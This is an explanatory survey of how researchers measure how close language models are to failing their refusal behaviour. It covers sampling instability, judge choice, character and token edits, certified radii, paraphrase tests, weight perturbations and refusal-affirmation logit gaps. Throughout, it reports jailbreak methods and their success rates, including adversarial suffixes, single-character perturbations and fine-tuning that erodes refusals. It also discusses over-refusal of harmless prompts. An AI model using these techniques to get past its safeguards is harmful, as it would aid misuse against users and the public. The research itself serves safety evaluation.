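# Measuring how far a language model is from failing its safety behavior

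## What it means for a model to be close to failing

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse some requests, including those for help with weapons, fraud or malicious code. A model's safety margin is how much change, effort or luck it would take for the model to comply with a request it now refuses. In the usual safety test, testers send the model a list of harmful requests and report the percentage it refuses. This percentage does not measure the safety margin, because a request the model would have answered on the next try counts the same as one it would refuse ten thousand times in a row.

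Researchers have tried to measure a model's margin from failure in several ways. Some look for the smallest edit to a request that turns a refusal into an answer. Others compare the scores a model gives to refusing and complying words, or measure distances inside the network. Still others count the attempts, computation or hours of expert work an attacker needs. Each approach has its own unit, and converting between them is difficult.

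### From request to refusal

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the network represents the text as a long list of numbers, called the hidden state. The model uses the final hidden state to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. In a process called sampling, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the highest-scoring token, and at higher temperatures it picks less likely tokens more often.

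Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and does not carry it out. Training raises the probability of a refusal but does not guarantee one, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply with a harmful request anyway.

Two sets of requests recur in the experiments. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced AdvBench, a list of about 500 harmful requests written as instructions. The copy that *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) used has 520. HarmBench, from Mazeika and colleagues, has 510 harmful behaviors, ranging from cybercrime to copyright violation. Of these, 400 are text only and 110 include an image.

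Because of sampling, the same request can get different answers. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 requests to four fairly small open models, 20 times each across four temperatures, and labeled each reply as one of three types: refusal, partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests did not get the same label all 20 times. Some of these requests varied only between refusal and partial answer. If partial answers count as refusals, the average share of unstable requests falls from 24.9% to 11.4%, so a single test run could still give either result for about one request in nine.

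A judge also has to decide whether each reply counts as compliance. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model, and the choice can greatly change the result. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) scored one translation-based attack with several judges. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests on which the attack is judged to succeed, was 96.0% with a rule that looks for refusal phrases and 2.7% with a language model that checks whether the reply is useful. Many of the replies only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor any help.

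### Two perfect scores, two margins

Plain harmful requests no longer distinguish models very well. In *MUSE* (2026), which tests models on text and other kinds of input, models refused 90–99% of these requests in most combinations of model and input type. Refusal rates this high and this close together miss the more interesting differences between models.

Nguyen and colleagues gave 50 AdvBench requests to two open models, Llama 2-7B and Qwen3-8B. Neither complied with any, according to the stricter language-model judge. They then tried eight kinds of jailbreak on both models, and Qwen3 complied more often under seven of them. The widest gap was 46% for Qwen3 against 0% for Llama 2, and the one exception was a difference of a single request. The two models ran at different sampling settings, the phrase-matching judge had scored Qwen3 at 8% on the plain requests, and the researchers claim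 no statistical significance. Still, the results strongly suggest that the two models were not equally safe, even though both scored zero on the plain requests under the stricter judge.

The zero result was partly due to sending each request only once. When the researchers sent Llama 2 each unchanged request 100 times, the same judge found at least one successful reply for half of the 50 requests. Some of these may be the judge's mistakes, since it had 100 chances per request to make one.

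ASR also fails to distinguish between models at the other end of the scale. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) describes two hypothetical models, one that complies on the first attempt and one that refuses nine times before complying on the tenth. With a budget of ten attempts, both have an ASR of 100%. They would differ in "work factor", a term from classical computer security for the effort an adversary needs to break in.

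A model that refuses often can still refuse inconsistently. Of the four models Larsen tested, Qwen3 8B refused most often (92.5% of replies), yet its label varied on 27.7% of requests. Gemma 3 12B refused least often (78.5%) and varied least (18.4%). Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and a consistent model isn't necessarily safe, since it may consistently give half-answers.

### One prompt, then a whole model

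The cleanest definition of a margin is older than chatbots and comes from work on image classifiers, programs that assign a label to a picture. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, define the robustness of a classifier f at an input x as

ρ(f, x) = the smallest ε such that some change to x of size ε or less alters the label.

For a language model, x is a harmful request and the label is "refuse". ρ is then the distance from that request to the refusal boundary, which separates the requests the model refuses from those it answers. The definition doesn't specify what counts as a change or how to measure its size, and the later measures differ in these choices.

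A model has one such number for every request, and somebody who wants a single figure has to boil them down. Here are two invented models with margins on four requests, in arbitrary units:

| | Margins | Average | Worst | Share broken by changes up to 3 | Share broken by changes up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| Model B | 1, 9, 9, 9 | 7 | 1 | 25% | 25% |

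These figures are all correct. Model B is safer than Model A on average but less safe in its worst case, and Model A looks perfect against small changes but does very badly against medium ones.

This happens with real networks too. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) compared image classifiers trained by different methods. When each pixel could change by at most 1/255 of its range, one classifier erred on 38% of pictures and another on 43%. At 4/255 the order reversed, with the first erring on 68% and the second on 57%. They recommend reporting the whole distribution as a "robustness curve", which shows the share of inputs that can be flipped by a change of a given size or smaller, for every size.

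The choice of summary depends on the risk of concern. The average suits accidents across ordinary traffic. The worst case is more relevant to attacks, because an attacker picks the request. However, adding requests to the test can lower the worst case but never raise it, so two models' worst cases are comparable only when both are tested on the same requests. The full curve avoids most of this problem, but it is not a single number.

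### The boundary has two sides

A model can fail in two ways, which *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) calls harmful compliance and over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. A model that refused everything would have an unlimited margin on harmful requests, but it would be useless. Moving the refusal boundary further from harmful requests tends to make the model refuse more harmless ones.

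Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. The model's rate of unsafe replies on three broader sets of harmful requests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but its refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, rose from 2% to 74%. A margin measured only on harmful requests would have shown the improvement but not the increase in refusals of harmless prompts.

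López-Ávila and colleagues treat refusal as a probability between 0 and 1, so the boundary is a band of some width. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, tested four large models on 300 requests and found at most one request per model with a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. Gondil concludes that models switch rather sharply from nearly always complying to nearly always refusing. The design can't really support that conclusion, because each request came in only three wordings. Three replies can only give a rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so almost no requests could fall in the middle range. With 20 replies per request, Larsen found that for 7.9% of requests the most common label covered only 40–60% of the replies. Most of these requests asked for copyrighted text, where it is unclear what the model should do.

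### What an attack proves, and what it doesn't

Researchers usually cannot compute the true distance to the boundary, but they can find upper and lower bounds on it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes this approach for image classifiers. Any successful attack gives an upper bound. If a change of size 8 turned the refusal into compliance, the distance is at most 8. A lower bound requires a proof that no change up to a given size causes a failure. If the proof covers every change up to size 2, the distance is more than 2. Researchers call the size that such a proof covers a certified radius.

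*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that when an attack fails, there may be no successful change to find, or the search may have missed it. The paper's tests show how much the result can depend on the quality of the search. Against Llama-3-8B with a protective filter, the full attack succeeded on 88% of trials, while a version with the same budget that didn't account for the filter succeeded on 8%. Someone who ran only the weaker version might have concluded that the defense stops 92% of attacks. With a larger budget, the full attack succeeded on 99.3% of trials.

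Published defenses have repeatedly seemed more robust than they were. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) tested 12 of them, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks designed for each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original rates were accurate for the attacks tested, but they did not set a lower bound on what a successful attack would need.

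Weng and colleagues' lower bound also shows how a score relates to a distance. For each rival label, the bound divides the gap between the winning label's score and the rival's by the fastest rate at which changing the input can shrink that gap. The smallest result over all rivals is a distance within which the label cannot change. If the gap is 4.6 and one unit of change can shrink it by at most 2, the label is safe up to a distance of 2.3. If one unit can shrink it by 46, the label is safe only up to 0.1. The formula requires inputs that vary smoothly, as pixels do and words don't, but a language model's input can also have a large score gap and still be close to the boundary if small changes shrink the gap quickly.

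### One hundred to one is not one in a hundred

The refusal–affirmation gap is the logit of the highest-scoring refusal token minus the logit of the highest-scoring affirmative token, measured at the first word of a reply. Suppose the gap is 4.6. At temperature 1, the odds between two tokens are e raised to the difference of their logits, so the refusal token is about 100 times as likely as the affirmative one (e^4.6 ≈ 99.5).

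Now suppose instead that a model complies with some request in 1% of attempts, each independent of the others. The average wait for the first compliance is 1/0.01, or 100 attempts. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − 0.99^N, which passes one half at the 69th attempt. (The share of requests that fall within N attempts is written ASR@N.)

The chance that a reply opens affirmatively can differ from the chance that it complies, mainly because a reply can open agreeably and then decline, or open with a refusal and then comply. Mazeika and colleagues test their judges on replies of the second kind. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1% of replies open affirmatively and the other 99% open with a refusal, which is a gap of 4.6 at the first word. If half of the affirmative openings lead to real help, and 2% of the refusals do, the chance of compliance is 0.5% plus 1.98%, or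 about one attempt in 40. With the same gap, the chance is one in 1,000 if only a tenth of the affirmative openings lead to real help and the refusals never do.

Temperature also changes the odds without changing the logits. Halving it to 0.5 squares the odds, to roughly 9,900 to 1. And a real attacker doesn't sample repeatedly from the same distribution. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that near-duplicate attempts, independently varied ones and attempts adapted to the defense all produce different curves of cumulative success, so there may be no fixed 1% to use in the formula.

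### Two tests for any measure

A number that moves when a model gets safer is easy to produce. To be worth relying on, it should pass two tests.

The first is whether the measure predicts failures that were not used to produce it. Bastani and colleagues gave an early example of a measure that did not. They retrained an image classifier on adversarial examples found by one search algorithm. The classifier then appeared more robust when measured with that algorithm, but not when measured with a better one. For language models, the equivalent question is whether a margin measured with one attack helps predict how the model responds to a different attack, or what happens after the model is released to the public.

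The second is comparability, or whether the same number means the same thing in different models. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) measures each prompt's margin, the distance between a classifier's score for the prompt and its decision threshold. In all three models studied, the harmful prompts that a safety intervention failed to fix had smaller margins on average than those it fixed. The margin was therefore informative, but the scores are on a different scale in each model, so the study compares margins only within a model. A margin of 3 might be large in one model and small in another.

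## The smallest change that turns a refusal into compliance

For pictures, the smallest change that alters a classifier's label is easy to define. A picture is a grid of numbers, so researchers can define the size of a change, ε, as the largest change to any pixel's value, and they can make ε as small as they like. When ε is tiny, the two pictures look the same to a person and should get the same label, so a classifier that labels them differently has made a mistake.

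Neither part of this reasoning holds for text. No token lies halfway between two others, so the smallest possible change is one token or one letter. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) also note in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable. Their example is Shakespeare's line comparing someone to a summer's day. Replacing "summer" with "winter" changes four letters and reverses the meaning, while a badly misspelled version changes more letters but keeps the meaning.

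A margin for text therefore needs a unit of change and a rule for which changes count. Morris and colleagues list four kinds of rule: the new text must keep the meaning, stay grammatical, stay close to the original in spelling, or look unaltered to a reader. They examined two attacks that fool review classifiers by swapping words for synonyms. People rated whether the swaps preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the averages for the two attacks were 3.28 and 2.70. In one example, a "riveting" film became a "baffling" one and the classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative, which seems correct for the new text. With stricter checks on meaning and grammar, the success rate of one attack fell from over 80% to under 20%.

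The same problem arises with refusals. If an edit removes the harm from a harmful request, the model should comply, so the edit does not measure the model's margin.

### Letters, tokens and embeddings

In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) adapt the image definition to text by counting character edits. The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. "Hello" is one edit from "Helo" and two from "Haloo". A model is k-robust at a sentence if it gives the same answer to every sentence within k edits of it.

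Checking every variant of a sentence quickly becomes impractical as the number of edits grows. By their formula, a 50-character sentence in an alphabet of 100 characters has up to about 10,000 variants at one edit and about 100 million at two. Researchers therefore search for a change that works, which gives only an upper bound on the distance. Abad Rocamora and colleagues' search method changed a news classifier's answer on 98.5% of sentences, with an average of 3.7 edits. TextFooler, one of the two synonym attacks above, succeeded on 79% and altered 53 characters on average. It swaps whole words without trying to minimize character changes, so its result greatly overestimates the classifier's margin in characters.

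A second unit is the number of tokens replaced, however similar the new tokens are to the old ones. A third is the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens as they enter the network. Embedding distance is continuous, so the mathematics developed for images applies again, but most points in embedding space don't correspond to any token. Distance between hidden states deeper in the network is a separate measure.

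*Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) found that adding one character can be enough to turn a refusal into compliance, which is the shortest possible distance measured in characters.

### How noise yields a guarantee

Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the distance by randomized smoothing, a technique from image classification that tests a system on many noisy copies of an input and reasons about the average. They apply it to a detector, a language model with instructions to judge whether a request is harmful. The detector's score is near 1 for harmful requests and near 0 for harmless ones. The proof goes as follows:

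1. Take a harmful request and make many noisy copies. In the simpler version of the method, the software masks each token with probability β, independently of the others.
2. Run the detector on every copy and average the scores. Call the average p.
3. Suppose an attacker replaces d tokens. In a share β^d of the noisy copies, the masks happen to hide all d of them. These copies look exactly as they would have without the attack, so the detector's scores on them stay the same.
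4. The remaining copies, a share 1 − β^d, contributed at most 1 − β^d to the original average. The copies that hide the attack therefore contributed at least p − (1 − β^d), and this much survives even if the detector now scores zero on everything else.
5. Compare this figure with the threshold τ above which the system treats a request as harmful. The certified radius is the largest d for which the figure stays at or above τ.

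Nothing in the argument depends on the inside of the network, which is why it works even for a closed model such as GPT-4o.

The main test used β = 0.1 and τ = 0.000046. If p is 0.99, the average is at least 0.99 − 0.9 = 0.09 after one token is replaced, but the guaranteed minimum falls to zero after two, so the radius is 1. A p of 0.999 gives a radius of 2 and 0.9999 gives 3, so each additional token requires another 9 in p. Even a perfect detector has a radius of only 4, because replacing five tokens lowers the guaranteed minimum to 0.1^5 = 0.00001, which is below τ.

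The threshold τ is so low that, if the detector gives only yes-or-no answers, the system treats a request as harmful when about one noisy copy in 22,000 gets a yes. Chen and colleagues chose this value by testing harmless prompts, and they caution that their calibration is not an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate. When they raised τ to 0.1 or 0.5, the average radius fell to zero. This is because, with β at 0.1, a single replaced token remains visible in 90% of the copies, so the guarantee given by the formula can never exceed 0.1.

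These are the average radii of detectors built on four models, for 50 AdvBench requests and a million noisy copies of each request. The second version of the method replaces tokens at random instead of masking them. The third replaces characters at random, so its radii are measured in characters.

| Noise | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | Estimated limit set by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
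| Masked tokens | 1.00 | 1.92 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.12 |
| Random tokens | 1.02 | 1.86 | 1.54 | 2.02 | 2.12 |
| Random characters | 2.25 | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.84 | 4.04 |

Even the best detector, then, comes with a guarantee against the replacement of about two tokens.

### When two words carry the harm

The last column of the table shows that a better detector could hardly increase the radius on these requests. Let K be the smallest number of tokens that must be removed to make a request harmless. A request might need both a harmful action and a target, in which case K is 2. Replacing those two tokens makes the request harmless, so a detector that still called it harmful would be wrong. A correct detector's radius is therefore at most K − 1, or one token in this example. Chen and colleagues estimated K by hand for each of the 50 requests, and K − 1 averaged 2.12.

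The same limit applies to the noise. With probability β^K, it masks all K important tokens, and the detector has nothing harmful to find in those copies. So p is at most 1 − β^K. Substituting this bound into the formula from step 4 gives at most β^d − β^K, which is positive only if d < K.

Longer requests should allow larger radii. To test this, the researchers repeated each request five times, which raised the estimated limit set by meaning to 14.6 tokens. The certified radius for Llama-3-8B with masking rose only to 3.88 at β = 0.1 and 6.84 at β = 0.25. These figures are just below 4 and 7, the highest values the formula allows even for a perfect detector. The method is therefore what limits the certified radii here, and the detector could be much more robust than this method can prove.

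A radius can also be large because the detector ignores part of the request. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues left the first ten tokens of each request unchanged and added noise only to the rest, including some padding at the end. With masking, the average radius was 6.57 tokens at β = 0.25 and 12.35 at β = 0.5. At β = 1 it was infinite, because the detector could use only the first ten tokens and no later change could affect its answer. They point out that such a radius is misleading, since a few words at the end can change what a request means.

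### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate covers the detector, not the chat model's own refusal. Chen and colleagues describe how one could similarly certify the chat model's replies, but expect this to be difficult in practice. The main certificate also covers only token replacements, not insertions or deletions. It doesn't usefully cover rewording either, since paraphrasing a 12-token request may easily change ten tokens, far beyond a radius of two, without changing what is being requested.

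Attacks give only a loose upper bound on the smallest successful change. The strongest attack in the paper could add 20 tokens of its choice, and models with the two token-noise defenses still refused in 80–88% of cases. The researchers don't believe this figure reflects real robustness, because 20 tokens are more than enough to make the detector classify a harmful request as harmless. They suspect that the defenses' randomness disrupts the attack's search. The smallest successful change could therefore be almost anywhere between a handful of tokens and 20 or more.

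There is also little sign that attacks succeed less often on models with a larger radius. Vicuna-7B has the smallest radius in the table, about half that of Llama-3-8B, but with masking it resisted the attack slightly more often (86% vs. 80%). This is weak evidence either way, because the two tests used different noise levels and the gap is only three requests out of 50.

Other certificates face a similar trade-off. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) keeps a random sample of k of the N meaningful tokens in a prompt. If an attacker has changed 2 of 20 tokens, a sample of 5 excludes both 55% of the time, and a sample of 15 only 5% of the time. Smaller samples thus give a stronger guarantee but show the classifier less of the prompt. An ordinary model reads all 20 tokens, including the changed ones, so it gets no guarantee.

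*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) presents SmoothLLM, a randomized defense that makes copies of a prompt with random character changes and combines the model's responses. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that a jailbreak stops working once k or more of its characters change. Unlike a safety margin for the model, k measures how much change the jailbreak can withstand. The assumption rarely holds. In tests with two kinds of attack, success rates declined gradually as more characters changed and didn't drop to zero at any particular k. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* replaces the assumption with a weaker one, under which an altered jailbreak may still succeed with some small probability.

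### Smaller than a typo

Radii in embedding space look more precise, but it is hard to tell what they mean in words. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, gives a rare translation. The setting is a toy classifier of toxic comments, with a vocabulary of 3,000 words and 32 numbers per embedding. It reads one token at a time and updates a short list of numbers, its state, by a fixed linear rule:

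new state = A × old state + B × embedding of the next token

An attacker may shift every number in every embedding by up to δ. Because the rule is linear, it is easy to compute the lowest and highest final scores that these shifts can produce. If both scores fall on the correct side of the decision threshold, the classification holds for all shifts up to δ.

How fast the range of scores widens depends on the largest row sum of absolute values in the matrix A. If that sum is below 1, old disturbances fade as new ones arrive and the range stays bounded. In a classifier with ordinary training the sum was 1.091, so a disturbance could grow by up to 9.1% per token, or about 260-fold over 64 tokens. Thapliyal trained a second classifier with a penalty that brought the sum just below 1. At δ = 0.0001 the guarantee held for 59% of comments with the penalty and 41% without it. At δ = 0.001 the shares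 were 26% and 0.3%.

Thapliyal then measured how far apart the embeddings of related words are. A shift of 0.0001 is well below the average distance between a word and that word with a letter missing. A shift of 0.001 covers only the distance between the closest pairs of synonyms. So the radius at which most comments had a guarantee is smaller than the shift a typo typically causes. The comparison is rough, as Thapliyal acknowledges, because δ lets an attacker shift every token at once, while a typo affects a single word. A guarantee at 0.0001 may therefore be somewhat stronger than the comparison suggests.

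The same paper contains a good warning about continuous distances. Thapliyal also built a larger jailbreak detector, to which the proof does not apply, and attacked it in two ways. The first attack nudged the embeddings of 20 harmful requests within a small fixed distance. It barely moved the average score, from 3.681 to 3.675, where anything above zero counts as harmful. The second replaced whole tokens, at most ten per request, and got 28 of 30 plain harmful requests past the detector. A tester with only the first result would have concluded that the detector had an enormous margin. (Random noise on embeddings has another use, as a way to generate repeated attempts.)

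### The same request in other words

None of these distances handles rewording well, so instead of measuring a distance, some researchers write the same request in several ways and check whether the model treats all the versions alike.

The largest such data set here is ParaGuard, which Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) built in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* from harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They took 2,000 prompts from three existing collections and generated five paraphrases of each. A paraphrase had to be close to the original in meaning, according to a program that compares sentences, but not nearly identical in spelling. Three automatic safety checks also had to place it in a middle band of apparent risk. This produced about 10,000 prompts. They then ran nine models on each prompt at temperature 0 and used a list of refusal phrases to identify refusals.

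For every refused prompt, the researchers found the five most similar prompts that the same model had answered. They scored each pair by how much the two prompts differed in their token embeddings (40% of the score), the probabilities the model gave those tokens (10%) and how predictable the text was to the model overall (50%). The average over the five pairs is the prompt's Confusion Index. The Confusion Rate is the share of refused prompts with an index of 0.75 or more, and Confusion Depth is the standard deviation of the index.

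| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Average Confusion Index | Confusion Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% |
| o3 | 8.15% | 0.743 | 29.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 0.737 | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.81% | 0.695 | 6.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.670 | 0.4% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused nearly the same number of prompts, 499 for one and 500 for the other, but their Confusion Rates differ a hundredfold. Anonto and colleagues conclude that how often a model refuses and how consistently it refuses are separate properties.

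The conclusion is plausible, but the hundredfold gap overstates the evidence for it. The two average indices differ by only 0.067. The cutoff of 0.75 is just above Mistral's average and farther above Qwen's, so a small shift in the index makes a large difference to the rate. The index also relies on each model's own embeddings and probabilities, and there's no reason 0.7 should mean the same thing in two models. The five similar prompts come from everything the model answered, not only from paraphrases of the same original, so some pairs may not share an intent. A simpler statistic would be the share of paraphrase groups in which a model answers some versions and refuses others, but the paper doesn't report it.

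Refusals also seemed more consistent where the wording looked risky. Among close paraphrases with risky wording, 5 of 18 refusals (27.8%) were above the cutoff, compared with 19 of 32 (59.4%) among low-risk paraphrases that shared much of the original's wording. The groups are small, so the pattern may not hold up.

ParaGuard contains no harmful requests, so it tests the refusal boundary only from the harmless side. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tests both sides. It counts harmful requests that a model handles safely in their standard wording but not when reworded, and it checks whether the reworded version keeps the harmful intent. Many rewordings, especially indirect ones, had lost some of that intent. The effect of rewording was smaller after accounting for this loss, but it remained. The same rewordings also made models refuse a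 comparable share of harmless prompts that they had answered before, so rewording seems to push requests across the boundary in both directions.

Changing only the grammar of a request can turn a refusal into compliance. In *Mood Matters* (2026), harmful requests were refused most often when phrased as commands (100%) or statements (98%). Harmless requests were also refused most often when phrased as commands (25%) or statements (30%).

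How well one prompt's margin predicts the margins of similar prompts depends on the shape of the boundary. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) sorted prompts into a grid by their characteristics and scored each cell on how far the model strayed from safe behavior. For Llama-3-8B, 94% of the cells were above the failure threshold of 0.5. For GPT-OSS-20B, 64% were, and safe and unsafe cells were mixed together, so small changes to a prompt could flip the outcome either way. GPT-5-Mini had no failing cells, but its average score of 0.47 was close to the threshold.

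### Asking the model

Asking the model whether it would refuse takes much less compute. Gondil had four models predict their response to each request and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model then received the same request in a new conversation, without its prediction. Overall, the predictions were right 95.7% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 88.9% for GPT-5.2 and 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B.

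Most of these predictions were easy because the models nearly always refused or nearly always complied. For requests closer to the boundary, which a model refused 20–40% or 60–80% of the time, accuracy was between 56% and 79%. Each request had only three wordings, so these were mostly requests where the model refused one or two of the three. Always guessing the more common outcome for each request would therefore be right about 67% of the time. The Claude models did somewhat better than this, GPT-5.2 roughly matched it, and Llama matched it at best.

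Stated confidence helped identify correct self-predictions in only some models. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the highest confidence rating, 5, which it did for 85% of requests, it was right 98.3% of the time. Llama was right only 76.3% of the time at the same rating, and 80% of GPT-5.2's errors came with the highest rating. A 5 from one model therefore can't be compared with a 5 from another. Self-prediction is also least reliable for requests where the margin is small.

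### Changing the weights instead of the prompt

Researchers can also change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, instead of the prompt. Peng and colleagues (2024) found what they called a safety basin. As *HarmRLVR* (2025) describes it, small random changes to the weights leave a model safe, but beyond a certain size safety deteriorates sharply. Their VISAGE score averages the model's safety over many random directions of change. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses the score to track safety during further training, and *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses it to compare ways of restoring safety, the best of which scored 56.1. The first of these papers adjusts the range of changes to each model and the second uses a fixed range, so their scores are not comparable. A bigger problem is that real changes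 to a model aren't random. *AsFT* (2025) found that the basin is wide in the direction in which safety training had moved the weights and much narrower in harmful directions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that training on an unrelated, harmless task can start out in a safe direction and still curve into the sensitive region. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), training on as few as 100 random harmless examples disrupted refusals in mid-sized Llama and Qwen models. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) notes that even rounding the weights to save memory may weaken a model's safety. A high average over random directions is therefore weak evidence that a model will stay safe when somebody adapts it for ordinary use.

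## The gap between refusal and compliance scores

The measures so far change the prompt or the weights and check whether the model still refuses. It takes less compute to leave both unchanged and measure how much more likely the model is to refuse than to comply. The next-token logits contain this information, and computing them takes one forward pass per request, with no search or repeated sampling.

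Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, measure the refusal–affirmation gap, which is the highest refusal-token logit minus the highest affirmative-token logit at the start of the reply. They built the two token lists by sending models harmful, harmless and neutral questions and selecting by hand from the first tokens of the replies. The refusal list has about two dozen entries, including "Sorry", "cannot" and "Unfortunately". The affirmative list has eight, including "Certainly" and "Yes".

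The measure relies on refusals being visible at the first token. Li and Liu checked this assumption on the 520 AdvBench requests with one small model each from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. At temperature 0, 92.1–98.8% of replies opened with a token on the refusal list, depending on the model. Most of the other replies opened with a longer preamble. So the assumption holds for most plain requests, although a few listed words, such as "However" and "No", could also open a helpful reply.

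### What safety training adds

Li and Liu compared each model with its base version, the network before its developers trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They gave both versions the requests in the same chat format. The last column gives the trained model's median gap as odds at temperature 1.

| Model | Median gap, base | Median gap, trained | Top refusal token vs. top affirmative token |
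|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −3.8 | +1.5 | 4.5 to 1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +0.8 | +12.7 | about 330,000 to 1 |
| gemma-2-2b | +2.4 | +14.8 | about 2.7 million to 1 |

Training widened the gap on 97.5–99.8% of requests. This is a useful sanity check but an easy one to pass, since refusal training largely teaches a model to produce the words on the refusal list. Two of the base models already had a positive median gap, so a positive gap alone does not show that a model has had safety training.

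At the trained Qwen model's gap of 1.5, if the choice were only between the two top tokens, sampling at temperature 1 would pick the affirmative one about 18% of the time. In another of Li and Liu's tests, the same model complied with only 2% of harmful requests when nothing was added to them, so a tester who saw only that figure would think the model very safe.

### Eight times the gap, almost the same attack success

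A gap of the same size does not indicate the same resistance to jailbreaking in every model. The median gap is more than eight times as large in Llama-3.2-1B as in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Li and Liu's attack succeeded on 91.4% of requests with Llama and 95.2% with Qwen. The attack searches for short additions to the prompt that close the gap. Li and Liu selected eight additions per model family and counted an attack as successful if at least one worked.

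Both figures are close to 100%, where differences between models are hard to see, so the weaker attacks in the same paper are more informative:

| Addition to the prompt | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | gemma-2b-it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed word | 58.5% | 22.9% | 20.4% |
| One mostly random text | 70.8% | 67.5% | 8.7% |
| Eight mostly random texts | 87.7% | 88.7% | 27.9% |
| Eight texts found by the search | 95.2% | 91.4% | 62.7% |

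With the single fixed word, the order of the models is the one the gaps would predict. With random text it isn't. Llama and Qwen fail about equally often despite very different gaps, while Llama and Gemma have similar gaps and very different failure rates. (The Gemma comparison is shaky because the paper reports the gap for "gemma-2-2b" and the attack results for "gemma-2b-it", which are names of two different models.)

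The protection also depends on how quickly changes to the input shrink the gap, as in Weng and colleagues' bound for image classifiers. For example, a short addition might shift Llama's scores by ten and Qwen's by two, and then Llama's larger gap would offer little extra protection.

The gap tracks attack success somewhat better within a model family. Li and Liu report that the gap grows roughly in proportion to the width of the network's layers. Over the same range of sizes, the success rate of the eight additions fell from 95.2% on Qwen2.5-0.5B to 82.9% on the 7B version and 37.9% on the 72B version. In the Llama family it fell much less, from 91.4% at 1B to 83.3% at 70B. However, Li and Liu searched for the additions only on the smallest model of each family, so some of the decline may be because the additions work less well on models they were not made for.

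The attack results do not seem to depend on which requests were used. Averaged over 13 models, the additions succeeded on 75.8% of the 50 requests used in the search and 77.0% of the other 470. On 200 HarmBench requests, the average was 75.8%. All these figures come from one judge model, and a stricter judge would lower them.

The gap also describes only the chat model, whereas a deployed product may have other safeguards. When Li and Liu added a second model to screen the replies for harmful content, the attack success rate fell to 9.8% for Llama-3.2-1B and 12.9% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, although neither model's gap had changed.

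### Which words count

In their discussion, Li and Liu write that the gap is largest for Qwen and smallest for Llama, at 2–4 logits, but their medians show a much larger gap for Llama than for Qwen. They don't reconcile the two results. The results probably differ because the comparison in the discussion, described in an appendix, included much larger models and used a different calculation, with a stock apology as the only refusal entry and the tokens of their attack texts as the affirmative list.

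In another appendix, Li and Liu show how much the choice of words can matter by recomputing the gap on 100 AdvBench requests with several versions of the lists. One version had only three refusal and three affirmative entries. Another changed how the lists treat spaces, because many tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) have separate tokens for a word with and without a space in front. The table gives the average gap and, in brackets, the share of requests with a positive gap.

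| Word lists | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.4 (99%) | 12.7 (100%) | 14.3 (100%) |
| With synonyms added | 4.4 (99%) | 12.7 (100%) | 14.3 (100%) |
| Three entries each | 1.8 (85%) | −0.3 (52%) | 0.9 (79%) |
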